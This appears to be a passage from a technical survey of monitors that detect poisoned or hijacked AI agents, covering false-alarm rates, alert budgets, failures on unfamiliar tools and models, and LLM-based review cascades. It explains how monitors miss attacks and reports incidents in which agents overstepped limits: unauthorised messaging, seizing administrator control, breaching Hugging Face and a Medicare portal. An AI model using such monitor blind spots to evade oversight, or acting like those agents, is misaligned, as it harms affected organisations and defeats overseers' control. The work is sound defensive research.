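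The developers of a detector for poisoned agent memories first measured its false alarms on sessions in which an agent had been exposed to poison but resisted it. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) repeated the measurement on 4,160 ordinary harmless sessions with 13 language models and found a false-positive rate of 41.2 percent. In these sessions, the detector flagged an agent if and only if the agent recalled something from memory before sending an email, so the false-positive rate depended mainly on how often the model running the agent did this.

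Del Rosario (2025) reports an even higher false positive rate, 66.7 percent, in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*. Del Rosario trained Foundation-Sec-8B, a language model for security work, on 80,851 examples and asked it to label traces as benign, suspicious or malicious. The test had only 30 traces, 15 benign and 15 malicious. The model labelled 10 of the benign traces malicious and the other five suspicious. It labelled nine of the malicious traces correctly and the other six suspicious.

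With only 15 benign traces, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 85 percent. The exact rate hardly matters, because the model was at least as likely to label a benign trace malicious as a malicious one. If "suspicious" also counts as an alarm, it flagged all 30 traces, so under either definition its alarms carried no information at any attack rate.

Del Rosario blames the training data, an estimated 90 percent of which was about attacks. The model had apparently learned to treat any sequence of several steps as a threat. For example, when an agent queried a database, created a PDF report and emailed it, the model mistook this routine work for data theft. Lengthening the prompt to explain that most company workflows are harmless, with almost this exact workflow as an example, did not change the scores. The result suggests a risk in supervised training on too few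 harmless sessions, but it provides little evidence about detectors that learn from normal behaviour.

Evidence from real use is scarce. *ADR* (2026) reports on a monitor for a company's AI agents that filters sessions in two stages before people review them. Analysts judged 34 percent of the sessions in the review queue to be true positives and 49 percent to be false positives. The other 17 percent were correctly detected but not malicious, and came mostly from the company's own security testers. The false positives came largely from complex sessions, such as the analysis of large codebases. A precision of 34 percent is far higher than the formula gives for most of the detectors above, but many of the true positives were exposed credentials, a common problem, so the precision for rare attacks could be much lower.

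### Repeated testing

Even a very small false-positive rate produces many alarms if a monitor tests often enough. A monitor that checks five metrics every five minutes makes 5 × 288 = 1,440 tests a day. If it flags values more than three standard deviations from the mean, and the values are independent and normally distributed, 0.27 percent of the tests raise false alarms. That is about four a day for one agent, and almost 800 a day for a company with 200 agents.

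Real metrics are rarely independent. A busy hour raises calls, tokens and cost together for a dozen checks in a row, so false alarms tend to arrive in clusters. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) measured this effect for a data-leak detector with a nominal false-positive rate of 5 percent per call. If the flags were independent, about 69 percent of sessions would contain at least one. Clustering lowered the measured share to 59 percent, but a threshold that seems strict for a single call still interrupted most sessions.

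One remedy is to define the false-positive rate for the whole session. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines it as the probability that a safe sequence triggers an alarm at any step. Another remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a day at 5 percent, the error rate for each of the 1,440 tests is set to 0.05/1,440. This raises the limit from 3 to about 4.1 standard deviations.

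The stricter limit also misses more real changes. If an attack raises one metric by 3.5 standard deviations for a single five-minute check, the original limit catches it 69 percent of the time and the stricter one 26 percent. The loss is smaller if the attack lasts for several checks, because each check is another chance to detect it.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated repeated testing for ordinary machine-learning systems, not agents. The study used a standard dataset on people's jobs and incomes, with 14 features. On each of 30 simulated days, five detectors compared a new batch of records with a fixed reference set. The batches were drawn from that set, so every alarm was false.

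The population stability index, which is popular in industry, was very sensitive to the size of the batch. It sorts each feature's values into ten bins and computes

PSI = Σ (a_i − b_i) ln(a_i / b_i),

where a_i is the new batch's share in bin i and b_i the reference share. Singh's alarm limit was the usual 0.2. The index raised alarms on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 12 days on average with 150, on 1.6 days with 200 and on none with 300 or more. In small batches, chance alone moves the shares a good deal. With ten bins and n records, the index averages roughly 9/n even if nothing has changed, which is 0.18 for 50 records and 0.045 for 200. A fixed limit of 0.2 might therefore work for the invoice agent's 500 daily sessions but would be useless for an agent that runs 30 times a day.

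Singh's other tests raised false alarms on three days or fewer at every batch size, but for some this meant lower sensitivity. One of them, maximum mean discrepancy, detected none of the artificial changes in people's ages, even a shift of 20 years. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected that shift on 90 percent of days and a five-year shift on 30 percent.

Singh also concludes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduces false alarms, but the study's detailed results list identical counts with and without it for all three tests to which Singh applied it. The study also gives the corrected limit as 0.007, although 0.05 divided by 14 is about 0.0036. The correction is statistically sound, but this experiment provides no evidence of its effect.

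### Setting a review budget

A company can also start from the number of alarms its staff can read. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) writes this as choosing the threshold t that solves

maximise R(t) subject to F(t) ≤ α,

where α is the highest acceptable false-positive rate. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that a company can set such a threshold from harmless sessions alone, without knowing how common attacks are.

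The budget fixes the workload, but recall can fall as a result. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured this effect in a simulated company network with 26 kinds of attack. The simulation covers people, computers and services but not AI agents. An isolation forest found 36 percent of the attacks while raising 270 false alarms a day, but only 3 percent when limited to ten false alarms a day. The best combination of detectors found 71 percent within the same limit.

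That budget counts only false alarms. If analysts instead opened the ten highest-ranked cases each day, true or false, the best combination found 46 percent of the attacks. A fixed budget also becomes stricter as the number of people and the amount of traffic grow. When Canale multiplied both by ten but kept the limit of ten false alarms, the recall of one combination fell from 62 to 32 percent.

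Some detectors have no usable threshold within a given false-alarm budget. If 5 percent of harmless sessions get the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything also flags those sessions, so a budget of 2 percent allows no alarms at all. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which warns of failures while an agent works, had this problem in 25 of its 48 test runs, which produced no alarms with a budget of 10 percent. Recall reached 84 percent on one benchmark but at most 25 and 31 percent on two others. A company can mistake a silent monitor for a sign of safety, so it should test the monitor with planted attacks after setting the budget.

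### Ranking, grouping and combining alarms

Staff with little time can start with the alarms that have the highest expected damage. An alarm with a 1 percent chance of stopping a fraudulent payment of 900,000 euros is worth 9,000 euros, while one with a 30 percent chance of stopping a payment of 1,000 euros is worth 300. Staff are then more likely to miss small and medium-sized harms. If a fraudster keeps each forged invoice at 900 euros, the alarms may never reach the top of the list, even if the total becomes large. The damage from a leaked vendor list is also hard to estimate.

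Grouping alarms by session saves reviewers time when one cause triggers many alarms. If a month-end batch sets off 30 alarms about calls and tokens, the reviewer opens one case instead of 30. But suppose one of the batch's ten invoices is the forgery from session C. An alarm about its account number would stand out on its own, but in the group it is one of 31, and a reviewer who recognises the month-end pattern may close the whole case. Ranking groups by their most serious alarm reduces this risk.

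Staff can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. Waiting works for slow data extraction, which produces further signals, but not for a fraudulent payment.

Requiring two detectors to agree can raise precision considerably. Suppose both have R = 0.80 and F = 0.20, as in the first example, and err independently. They then agree in flagging 64 percent of attacked sessions and 4 percent of harmless ones. Among 1,000 sessions with 20 attacks, false alarms fall from 196 to about 39, and precision rises from 7.5 to about 25 percent, while missed attacks rise from four to about seven. This gain depends on the detectors erring independently. A count of calls and a count of tokens both flag session B, so requiring both would remove few false alarms of that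 kind.

A deployed system shows a similar trade-off between false alarms and misses. In the "auto mode" of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, classifiers based on language models approve or block actions. According to gu-log (2026), a blog that relays Anthropic's results, the first stage mistakenly flagged 8.5 percent of 10,000 real tool calls, and the full system 0.4 percent. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the first stage missed 6.6 percent and the full system 17 percent. If one call in 1,000 were bad, precision would be about 1 percent for the first stage and 17 percent for the full system. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 cases.

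Instead of requiring agreement, a monitor can add up evidence and give less weight to signals that occur all the time. Canale's version updates a risk r between 0 and 1 with each signal:

r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w), with w = s / (1 + f/10),

where s is the signal's strength and f the number of times a day its rule fires. A signal of strength 0.6 keeps nearly all of its weight if the rule fires once every ten days, but counts for only 0.05 if it fires 100 times a day. Compared with a much milder discount, this reduced false alarms from 290 to 30 a day with recall unchanged at 62 percent.

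The discount fails when an attack resembles something that has become common. A program that nobody in the company has run before is a useful warning sign if new programs are rare. When Canale added 300 harmless new programs a day, recall on attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70 to 5 percent. A company that constantly gives its agents new tools would weaken the same kind of signal, which offers the best chance of catching the vendor export in session D.

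## Unfamiliar tools, tasks and models

The first premise of the argument for anomaly monitoring is that an agent's normal behaviour is stable enough to learn. A first call to a tool like `export_vendors` is a useful signal only while first calls are rare. But companies keep giving their agents new tools and tasks, and they replace the models that run them. These changes make harmless behaviour look strange and can also cause a detector to miss harmful behaviour.

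### Four cases of novelty

New or harmful behaviour can lead to four outcomes, which need different remedies.

| Case | Example | Result | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless novelty that the detector flags | Session B, the month-end batch | False alarm | A history that includes month-ends |
| Harmful novelty that the detector flags | Session D, if a feature registers the new tool | Useful alarm | Fast review |
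| Harm inside the normal range | Large payments that have never had a second signature | No alarm | A written rule |
| Behaviour outside the recorded features | Session C, with default traces | No alarm | Another feature |

A session can move to another row when the features change. Session C is in the last row as long as the traces omit account numbers. It moves to the second row if the monitor checks whether an account is new for its vendor. If the monitor only checks whether the agent has ever paid the account, and the agent once paid it for a printer the fraudster sold the company, session C moves to the third row because the account looks familiar. Session D moves to the last row if the detector has no column for `export_vendors`.

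A longer history helps mainly with the first row. A detector can learn month-end patterns from a few years of traces, but not that large payments need a second signature if the agent has never asked for one.

### The missing closed world

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few network operators used anomaly detectors based on machine learning, although researchers had published many and machine learning had succeeded in other fields. Part of their answer is that an anomaly detector usually learns only from examples of normal behaviour and treats everything else as suspect. A spam filter, by contrast, learns from many examples of both spam and legitimate mail, and decides which of the two a new message resembles more.

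That works in a closed world, where the training examples cover everything normal, but in computer networks, new programs, new habits and odd faults keep producing harmless events that the examples don't cover. Sommer and Paxson argue that machine learning is much better at recognising things similar to what it was trained on than at finding new events that matter.

They also describe a "semantic gap" between an alarm and its meaning. A detector reports that something is unusual, but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack. For session D, an operator could understand the message "first call to `export_vendors`, after a payment" with little further explanation, but would need more to interpret a reconstruction error of 0.31. They advise choosing a narrow kind of attack first and then looking for features that would reveal it, which gives up some of the hope of catching attacks nobody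 has thought of.

How far this objection applies to agents depends on the agent. One that pays invoices with eight tools works in a fairly closed world, while a general assistant that connects to new tool servers on request does not. Tool coverage is one way to measure the difference:

κ = (test calls whose tool occurs in the training data) / (all test calls).

Session D has a coverage of 8/9, or 89 percent. Session B has full coverage even though its number of calls is far outside the usual range, so coverage measures only one kind of unfamiliarity.

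### How a new tool disappears from the features

A detector with columns only for the invoice agent's eight familiar tools leaves out the call to `export_vendors`, so sessions A and D get identical rows.

Adding a column for "any other tool" does not help if the list of known tools comes from the training sessions, as it usually does. The column is then zero in every training session, so an isolation forest never splits on it, and session D follows the same path as session A through every tree. A logistic regression cannot learn a weight for the column from these sessions either, and the usual penalty on large weights keeps the weight at zero.

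Neural networks that read the order of calls represent each known tool by a list of numbers learned in training, and all other tools by a shared "unknown" entry. If no unknown tool occurs in the training data, the network never learns useful numbers for that entry. It still produces a score for session D, but the new tool could raise that score, lower it or leave it unchanged, more or less arbitrarily.

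Detectors that embed text avoid this gap because an embedding model can process an unfamiliar tool name, but they may still misjudge the tool. For example, an embedding could place `export_vendors` close to the routine vendor lookup because both names refer to vendors, even though only the export tool copies the whole list.

### A rule for first calls

A rule that flags any call to a tool the agent has not called before catches session D. The rule needs only the tool's name, which default traces contain, and a gateway can apply it before the call goes out.

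The rule creates little work for the staff who monitor the invoice agent. If the agent gets one new tool a month and a reviewer adds each tool to the list after its first call, the staff read twelve alarms a year. At a company with 200 agents that each get five new tools a month, the rule would raise 1,000 alarms a month. If one first call a year were part of an attack, one in 12,000 alarms would be correct.

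A shared list for all agents would reduce alarms, perhaps to five a month if every agent gets the same tools. But after the first legitimate call by any agent, the tool would no longer raise an alarm for any of them, including agents that have no reason to export vendor data. Separate lists have a milder version of this weakness. If a clerk asks the invoice agent for an export on Monday and a reviewer approves the tool, an attack that uses the tool on Tuesday raises no alarm.

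The rule also depends on names, so it raises an alarm when a supplier only renames a tool but misses a change in what the tool does if the name stays the same. The Model Context Protocol supplies a description and an input schema with each tool, and a monitor can catch some of the missed changes by comparing these with stored copies. However, the code behind a tool may change without any change to its description or schema.

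### Rankings that reverse

Abbasi and colleagues tested how detectors they had trained on AgentDrift's synthetic sessions perform as tools become unfamiliar. At test time, they hid the names of a random share of AgentDrift's 103 tools. The sessions were otherwise unchanged, so any change in the scores came from the missing names. In the table, each detector keeps its threshold from training.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tool known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
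| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten metadata features | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Metadata and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The ranking of the three detectors at full coverage is reversed at zero coverage. At 77.5 percent coverage, tool counts still helped, with an AUROC of 0.853 against 0.830 for metadata alone. At 48.3 percent, the detector with tool counts and the one with metadata alone were nearly tied at 0.825 and 0.830. The recurrent network lost its lead over the detector with tool counts in the same range of coverage. A company that tests only on familiar tools would choose the network, which would be the worst of the three if the company's agents then got an entirely new set of tools. At 500 harmless sessions a day, the network's daily false alarms would rise from about 23 to about 370.

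Unfamiliar tasks affected detection much less. On 35 tasks absent from training, the detector with tool counts scored slightly higher than before and the recurrent network slightly lower, but neither change was distinguishable from chance. New people, companies and dates also had no measurable effect. These are mild kinds of novelty, though, because the tools stayed the same and one language model wrote every session.

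The reason for the reversal is easiest to follow in the logistic regression. It computes the log-odds of an attack as

g = w_A · z_A + w_B · z_B + b,

where z_A holds the rescaled tool counts, z_B holds the rescaled metadata, w_A and w_B are the learned weights, and b is a constant. If a session contains only unknown tools, all its counts are zero, and rescaling turns them into the same list of numbers for every such session. The first term is then a constant and can't help to rank the sessions. The ranking depends on w_B alone, and since training fitted w_B to work together with the tool counts, it does worse without them than weights fitted to metadata only.

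The constant also affects the number of alarms. In tests where Abbasi and colleagues left out one domain and all its tools, it was between 1.65 and 1.90. This multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by five to seven relative to an average training session, whether the session is harmless or attacked. The recurrent network's untrained "unknown" entry had a stronger effect. The part of the network that processes tools gave harmless sessions from the new domain log-odds about 6.5 higher than harmless training sessions, which multiplies the odds by more than 600.

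### What dropout repairs

The usual remedy for an input missing from the training data is to add it. Abbasi and colleagues did this with dropout, hiding parts of the input at random. For the recurrent network, they gave each tool a 20 percent chance of being replaced by the unknown entry. For the logistic regression, they added a second copy of the training sessions with all tool counts set to zero.

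The network with dropout no longer fell behind the detector with tool counts in any of the five left-out domains. Dropout did not lower its AUROC on familiar tools, which was 0.943. With every name hidden, its AUROC was 0.794, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5 and 7 percent at all levels of coverage. The logistic regression with dropout ranked sessions almost exactly as the metadata detector did, so its reversal became a near tie.

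Dropout hides tools in harmless and attacked sessions with the same probability, so the detector learns that an unknown tool is weak evidence of whether a session is harmless or attacked. This prevents a surge in false alarms after a company adds tools, but it doesn't help with session D, where the unknown tool is the evidence. A company that uses dropout would still need the rule for first calls.

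The crossing point near 50 percent is specific to these detectors and data. AgentDrift's domains have no tools in common, so leaving out one domain is an extreme test. When Abbasi and colleagues left out one group of tasks at a time in the recorded AgentDojo sessions, tool counts did not consistently perform worse than metadata.

### Thresholds in unfamiliar settings

A detector can still rank sessions well in a new setting but raise far too many or too few alarms because its threshold is too low or too high for that setting. Abbasi and colleagues also trained a detector on embeddings of each step, so it has no untrained entry for unknown tools. In domains left out of training, its AUROC stayed at or above 0.904. At the same threshold, however, its false-positive rate rose from 0.1 percent to 4.6, 4.9 and 10.6 percent in the medical, coding and web domains, and its recall fell to 34.5 percent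 in banking and 62.0 percent in email.

A company can reset a threshold without labels by running the detector on recent sessions and moving the threshold until it flags the same share of sessions as before the change. With 200 unlabelled sessions from each new domain, this lowered the false-positive rate of the detector with tool counts from 50–72 percent to 22–31 percent. For the recurrent network without dropout, recall was only 12–27 percent after a similar calculation at a 2 percent attack rate.

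The second result shows the limit of the method. Moving a threshold restores the number of alarms but does not change how the detector ranks sessions. If attacked sessions no longer rank near the top, a threshold that keeps the number of alarms constant misses most of those sessions.

### From one benchmark to another

In their hardest test, Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift and ran them on the recorded AgentDojo sessions, which have different tools, tasks and attacks. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools occur in AgentDrift, and coverage was 7.5 percent. About 70 percent of the test sessions contained no familiar tool.

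None of the trained detectors did better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.473 and 0.520. The logistic regression with tool counts flagged 22.4 percent of harmless sessions and 22.5 percent of compromised ones, so its alarms did not help identify compromised sessions.

Abbasi and colleagues checked whether detectors scored low on AgentDojo because its attacks are hard to detect. They trained the same kinds of detector on some AgentDojo tasks and tested them on others. Scores ranged from 0.741 for the metadata features to 0.996 for a detector that reads all the words. AgentDojo's attacks are thus detectable, at least for a detector that has seen others like them. The word-based detector scored only 0.520 after training on AgentDrift, where it had learned the data generator's wording. The two benchmarks differ in so many respects that nobody can tell how much of the failure is due to the tools.

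AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta's LlamaFirewall project, did transfer. At each step, a language model compares the agent's actions with the user's request to judge whether the agent has adopted someone else's goal. The monitor needs no baseline of past sessions and does not read the tools' responses. On AgentDojo, it reached an AUROC of 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

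Most of AlignmentCheck's alarms would still be false if attacks were rare. With the open model, its own decision rule flagged 90.0 percent of compromised sessions and 17.3 percent of harmless ones. At a 2 percent attack rate, that gives a precision of 9.6 percent, or about nine false alarms for every true one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged only 3.8 percent of AgentDojo's harmless sessions, which raises precision to 32 percent, but the test had so few harmless sessions that the true figure could be between 20 and 59 percent. On AgentDrift, the same model flagged 31.3 percent of harmless sessions, and precision was 5.4 percent. Companies therefore have to test a monitor on their own traffic, even if it needs no training.

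AlignmentCheck also depends on meaningful tool names. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all names, its AUROC on AgentDrift fell from 0.856 to 0.765. They also warn that its AgentDojo score may be inflated, because Meta had already evaluated the prompt on that benchmark.

### Agents without a history

An agent has no baseline on its first day, so everything it does is new. How long this cold start lasts depends on how many rare but harmless things the agent does.

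Suppose there are 50 such behaviours, for example paying in a particular foreign currency, and each occurs independently in 1 percent of sessions. After 100 sessions, each has a 37 percent chance of not having occurred, so about 18 are missing from the baseline, and about one in six new sessions will contain at least one of those 18. After 300 sessions, two or three are missing, and about one in 40 new sessions will contain at least one of them.

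The invoice agent runs 300 sessions before the end of its first day. But sessions on the same day have a lot in common, and sessions from the first week won't cover a month-end, however many there are. An agent that runs ten times a day would take a month to reach 300 sessions, and the company might change the agent's tools in the meantime.

A company can monitor a new agent using the baseline of a similar one. This should work best when both agents do the same job with the same tools, such as invoice agents in two offices. The transfer results suggest that a detector built for one agent may be worthless for an agent with different tools. The company can also run the new agent on test tasks before it goes live, but people who write test tasks tend to leave out the unusual requests that later cause false alarms.

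During this period, it is safer to require a person's approval for payments, deletions and other calls that are hard to undo. Approval takes staff time and doesn't guarantee a clean baseline, because if a reviewer approves a bad payment, the detector learns it as normal.

### New versions of the agent and its model

A company can cause a second cold start by changing the agent's instructions, the software around it or the language model. In their escape-room tests, Ma and colleagues found that a detector's accuracy can depend heavily on which model produced the traces.

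Suppose the invoice agent has averaged eight calls per session with a standard deviation of 1, and the monitor flags sessions with more than 11. If call counts are roughly normally distributed, 500 sessions a day will produce less than one false alarm a day on average. A new model then checks its work more often and averages ten calls, with the same standard deviation. About 16 percent of sessions now exceed the limit, producing about 80 false alarms a day.

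The staff would at least notice that something had changed. The problem is easier to miss if the new model is more efficient. If it averages six calls, a hijacked session with four extra calls has ten, which is still under the old limit. The alarms stop, and the monitor has become less sensitive even though nobody changed it.

One remedy is to store the agent's version with each trace and keep a separate baseline for each version. This keeps the old version's behavior out of the new version's baseline, but every release starts with an empty baseline, and a team that changes the agent's instructions twice a week will never collect enough traces to fill one. Broader baselines, such as one per language model, fill faster but don't account for smaller changes to the agent.

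Before switching, a company can also run the old and new versions on the same recorded tasks and compare the results. It has to simulate the tools' responses, because a replay with real tools could, for example, pay an invoice again. If the new version makes a call that the old one never made, there is no recorded response to return, so the replay is least informative about the largest changes in behaviour.

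Both remedies require the company to know when the change happened, but a provider may update a model or remote tool without changing its name. A shift that begins in nearly all sessions within the same hour suggests an update, whereas an attack through one document is more likely to affect one session. However, staff who expect many false alarms after an update may dismiss a real attack that occurs during that period.

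### Baselines that already contain harm

A detector learns what is normal from its historical data, including any harmful activity in it. If a company was already paying a fraudster when monitoring began, the monitor treats those payments as normal and might raise an alarm when they stop. If the baseline is updated regularly, harm that grows slowly can also come to look normal. An attacker who learns what a monitor treats as normal can try to stay within those limits.

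Reviewing a random sample of the training sessions helps catch common problems. A reviewer needs to read 299 sessions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one example of a behaviour that occurs in 1 percent of sessions, and 2,995 if it occurs in 0.1 percent. The reviewer also has to recognise the behaviour as wrong, which is difficult when, for example, a forged invoice looks like a real one.

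Checks that don't depend on the agent's past are more effective for known kinds of harm. A company can compare every past payment with the vendor register and remove mismatches from the training data. It can also compare agents that do the same job, because an agent that has always skipped the second signature will differ from one that asks for it. This comparison may miss the problem if both agents run on the same instructions, because both may skip the signature.

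### The Hugging Face breach, July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published a technical report listing what its staff and monitoring tools had detected before and after the break-in.

| Date | What was noticed | By whom | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
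| About 26 May | An agent's messages to other agents and forbidden internet access | A team at OpenAI | Not stated |
| 27 June | A scan of the internal research network | A security monitoring tool | Responders traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | The failure of an overloaded internal software service | Monitoring systems | Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service and shut it down |
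| 16 July | The intrusion | Hugging Face | Hugging Face made it public |
| 19 July | Unusual calls to do with identities and permissions | A security monitoring tool | OpenAI began an investigation |
| 20 July | The same exposed credentials in both companies' investigations | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI linked the breach to its agents and stopped the tests |

The 27 June alert correctly flagged harmful novel behavior two weeks before the breach. The people who read it connected it with the right test and let the test continue. The report does not give their reasons, but strange network traffic is part of the task in a test of hacking skills. That context made the alert easy both to explain and to dismiss, which is the semantic gap that Sommer and Paxson described. The tests resumed on 7 July, two days after the outage alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face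 breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

The alert of 19 July concerned separate activity by agents inside OpenAI's own network, not the breach. Staff discovered the connection with Hugging Face when they investigated the alert. In its summary of the incident, OpenAI mentions no alert of its own during the three days of the breach and does not say what the monitoring tools recorded in that time.

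An outside analysis does little to fill this gap. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their report focuses on how the agents worked together, and that period excludes the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July.

The incident also shows that a baseline can already contain harm. Agents had been leaving each other unauthorised messages since 12 May, so a detector that learned from June's traffic would have treated them as normal. OpenAI later reviewed a training run of a model that contributed to the breach. It found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply while the overall rate had stayed roughly constant, so a monitor that only counted messages would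 have shown little change.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI makes this claim in hindsight and gives no false-alarm rate. An earlier alert might also have met the same response as the one on 27 June. Under a new procedure that addresses this problem more directly, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

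### The Medicare portal, June 2026

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending obtained non-public files from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's personal Medicare information, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

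OpenAI learned of the access about eight weeks later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it carried out this review after the Hugging Face incident.

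Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, learned of it from OpenAI, which emailed a public inbox on 10 September. The agency's security staff found the email in a daily check the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Albanese called the way OpenAI had notified the government "unacceptable".

The public accounts do not establish what any monitor showed on 18 June. The Information Age timeline has no entry between the access and OpenAI's record of it in August, so it is unclear whether a monitor at either organisation raised an alarm that nobody followed up, or raised none. Shortly before the access, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. A count of refused requests might have registered that attempt, but the timeline does not show whether anyone kept one.

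OpenAI's later review found the access in stored records, which rules out the explanation that OpenAI hadn't recorded enough information to identify it. A live monitor may still not have used the relevant features, or the behaviour may have fallen within the range that the monitor treated as normal.

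## Monitors that combine statistics, rules and language models

A language model can recognise some kinds of harm that a statistical detector misses, but running one on every session is expensive. Many newer monitors therefore use a cheaper detector to scan all sessions and a language model to read the ones it flags. Written rules or people then determine what happens next.

### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

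Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service with three layers. The first uses statistical and small machine-learning models to search the logs for outliers. The second examines the flagged sessions and returns a verdict with a plain-language explanation. The third looks at individual tool calls and the history of their parameters.

Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* identifies the second layer as a language model and describes one case. A user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time. The agent calls `list_inventory` repeatedly, with different starting points, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit policy, but the first layer flags the session because the calls are numerous and repetitive. The language model reads the exchange and classifies it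 as systematic scraping. The service reports "resource exhaustion" with critical severity and a probability of 95 percent, and recommends steps such as limiting or blocking the tool for that user.

The same trace could come from a warehouse manager who needs a full list for a stocktake. The language model can detect that the agent copied the catalogue, but the trace may not show whether the user was entitled to it. A probability of 95 percent is informative only if about 95 in 100 such findings are correct. Neither Google's overview nor Help Net Security gives accuracy figures.

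The service covers five categories of risk. Four come from a list by OWASP, a software security non-profit: tool misuse, abuse of identities and privileges, failures that cascade between agents, and rogue agents that abandon their assigned role. The fifth is resource exhaustion. Infinite loops and repeated retries count as cascading failures.

The service needs logs that include the text of prompts and responses, which default traces leave out. The agent must run on Google's platform and use the Python version of Google's development kit, and its logs must be stored in the US. Operators also have to switch the service on for each agent and let the scanner read the logs. A company can't use the service if it keeps text out of its logs for privacy or has to store them in Europe. The service is in private preview, so access is by application only. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform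 release notes* (2026) list no wider release between 1 October and 23 November.

PYMNTS's *Google Brings All Enterprise AI Agent Tools Under One Roof* describes the detection as "real time", but Google's overview says "near real-time". The service analyses logs outside the agent's own process, so it doesn't slow the agent down but can't stop the call it is analysing. An application can retrieve the findings and block later calls if severity and probability exceed set limits. That might stop the inventory agent partway through a large catalogue, but in session C, where the invoice agent pays a fraudster, the money would probably already be gone. The first layer may not even pass session C to the language model, because the session's call counts and durations are normal.

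### The limit of a cascade

Suppose a company has 100,000 sessions, of which 20 are harmful. The first layer passes 2,000 sessions, including 12 of the harmful ones, to a language model. The model flags 11 of those 12 as harmful, along with 1 percent of the harmless sessions it reads.

| Stage | Sessions | Harmful | Share harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All sessions | 100,000 | 20 | 0.02% |
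| Passed by the first layer | 2,000 | 12 | 0.6% |
| Confirmed by the second layer | 31 | 11 | 35% |

The recall of the whole cascade is

R = R₁ × R₂,

where R₁ is the share of harmful sessions that the first layer passes and R₂ is the share of those that the second layer confirms. Here it is 12/20 × 11/12, or 55 percent. A perfect second layer would raise it only to 60 percent, because the other eight harmful sessions never reach it.

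Loosening the first layer can help more. If it sent 5,000 sessions to the same language model, 16 of them harmful, the model would confirm about 15 of those 16, for a recall of 73 percent. The company would pay for two and a half times as many reviews.

It could also drop the first layer and review all 100,000 sessions, which would cost 2,000 dollars instead of 40 at an assumed 2 cents per review. Cheaper models could close that gap. PCQuest's *AI agents face tougher security tests as Cisco taps Claude Mythos* (2026) reports a claim by the network company Cisco that its specialised evaluation models cut costs by up to 98 percent compared with conventional language models. With the full saving, the reviews would cost about 40 dollars. However, Cisco's models evaluate agents' performance, so the claim doesn't show that they can find attacks.

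The first layer would be useful even if reviews were free. If the language model read every session with the same error rates, it would find about 18 of the 20 harmful sessions but raise about 1,000 false alarms instead of 20. The first layer removes most harmless sessions beforehand, which keeps precision at 35 percent instead of less than 2 percent.

### Sampling the unflagged sessions

If the company checks all 2,000 sessions that the first layer passed on, it learns that the language model found 11 of the 12 harmful ones, or 92 percent. This check cannot reveal the eight harmful sessions among the 98,000 that the first layer discarded, so the company could easily overestimate how much harm the whole monitor catches.

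To estimate what the first layer missed, the company has to review a random sample of the discarded sessions. If it reviews n of N discarded sessions and finds k harmful ones, it can estimate the total missed as

k × N/n.

In a sample of 980, each harmful session found would stand for 100. The sample has to be random, because reviewers who pick sessions that look suspicious will tend to look for the same signs as the detector.

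A small sample can reveal that the cascade misses many harmful sessions, but it is unlikely to catch a problem involving only a few. With eight harmful sessions among 98,000, a sample of 980 has only an 8 percent chance of containing any. If the sample contains none, the 95 percent upper confidence bound is still about 300 missed sessions, which would put the cascade's recall below 4 percent. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the eight, the company would have to review about 30,600 sessions.

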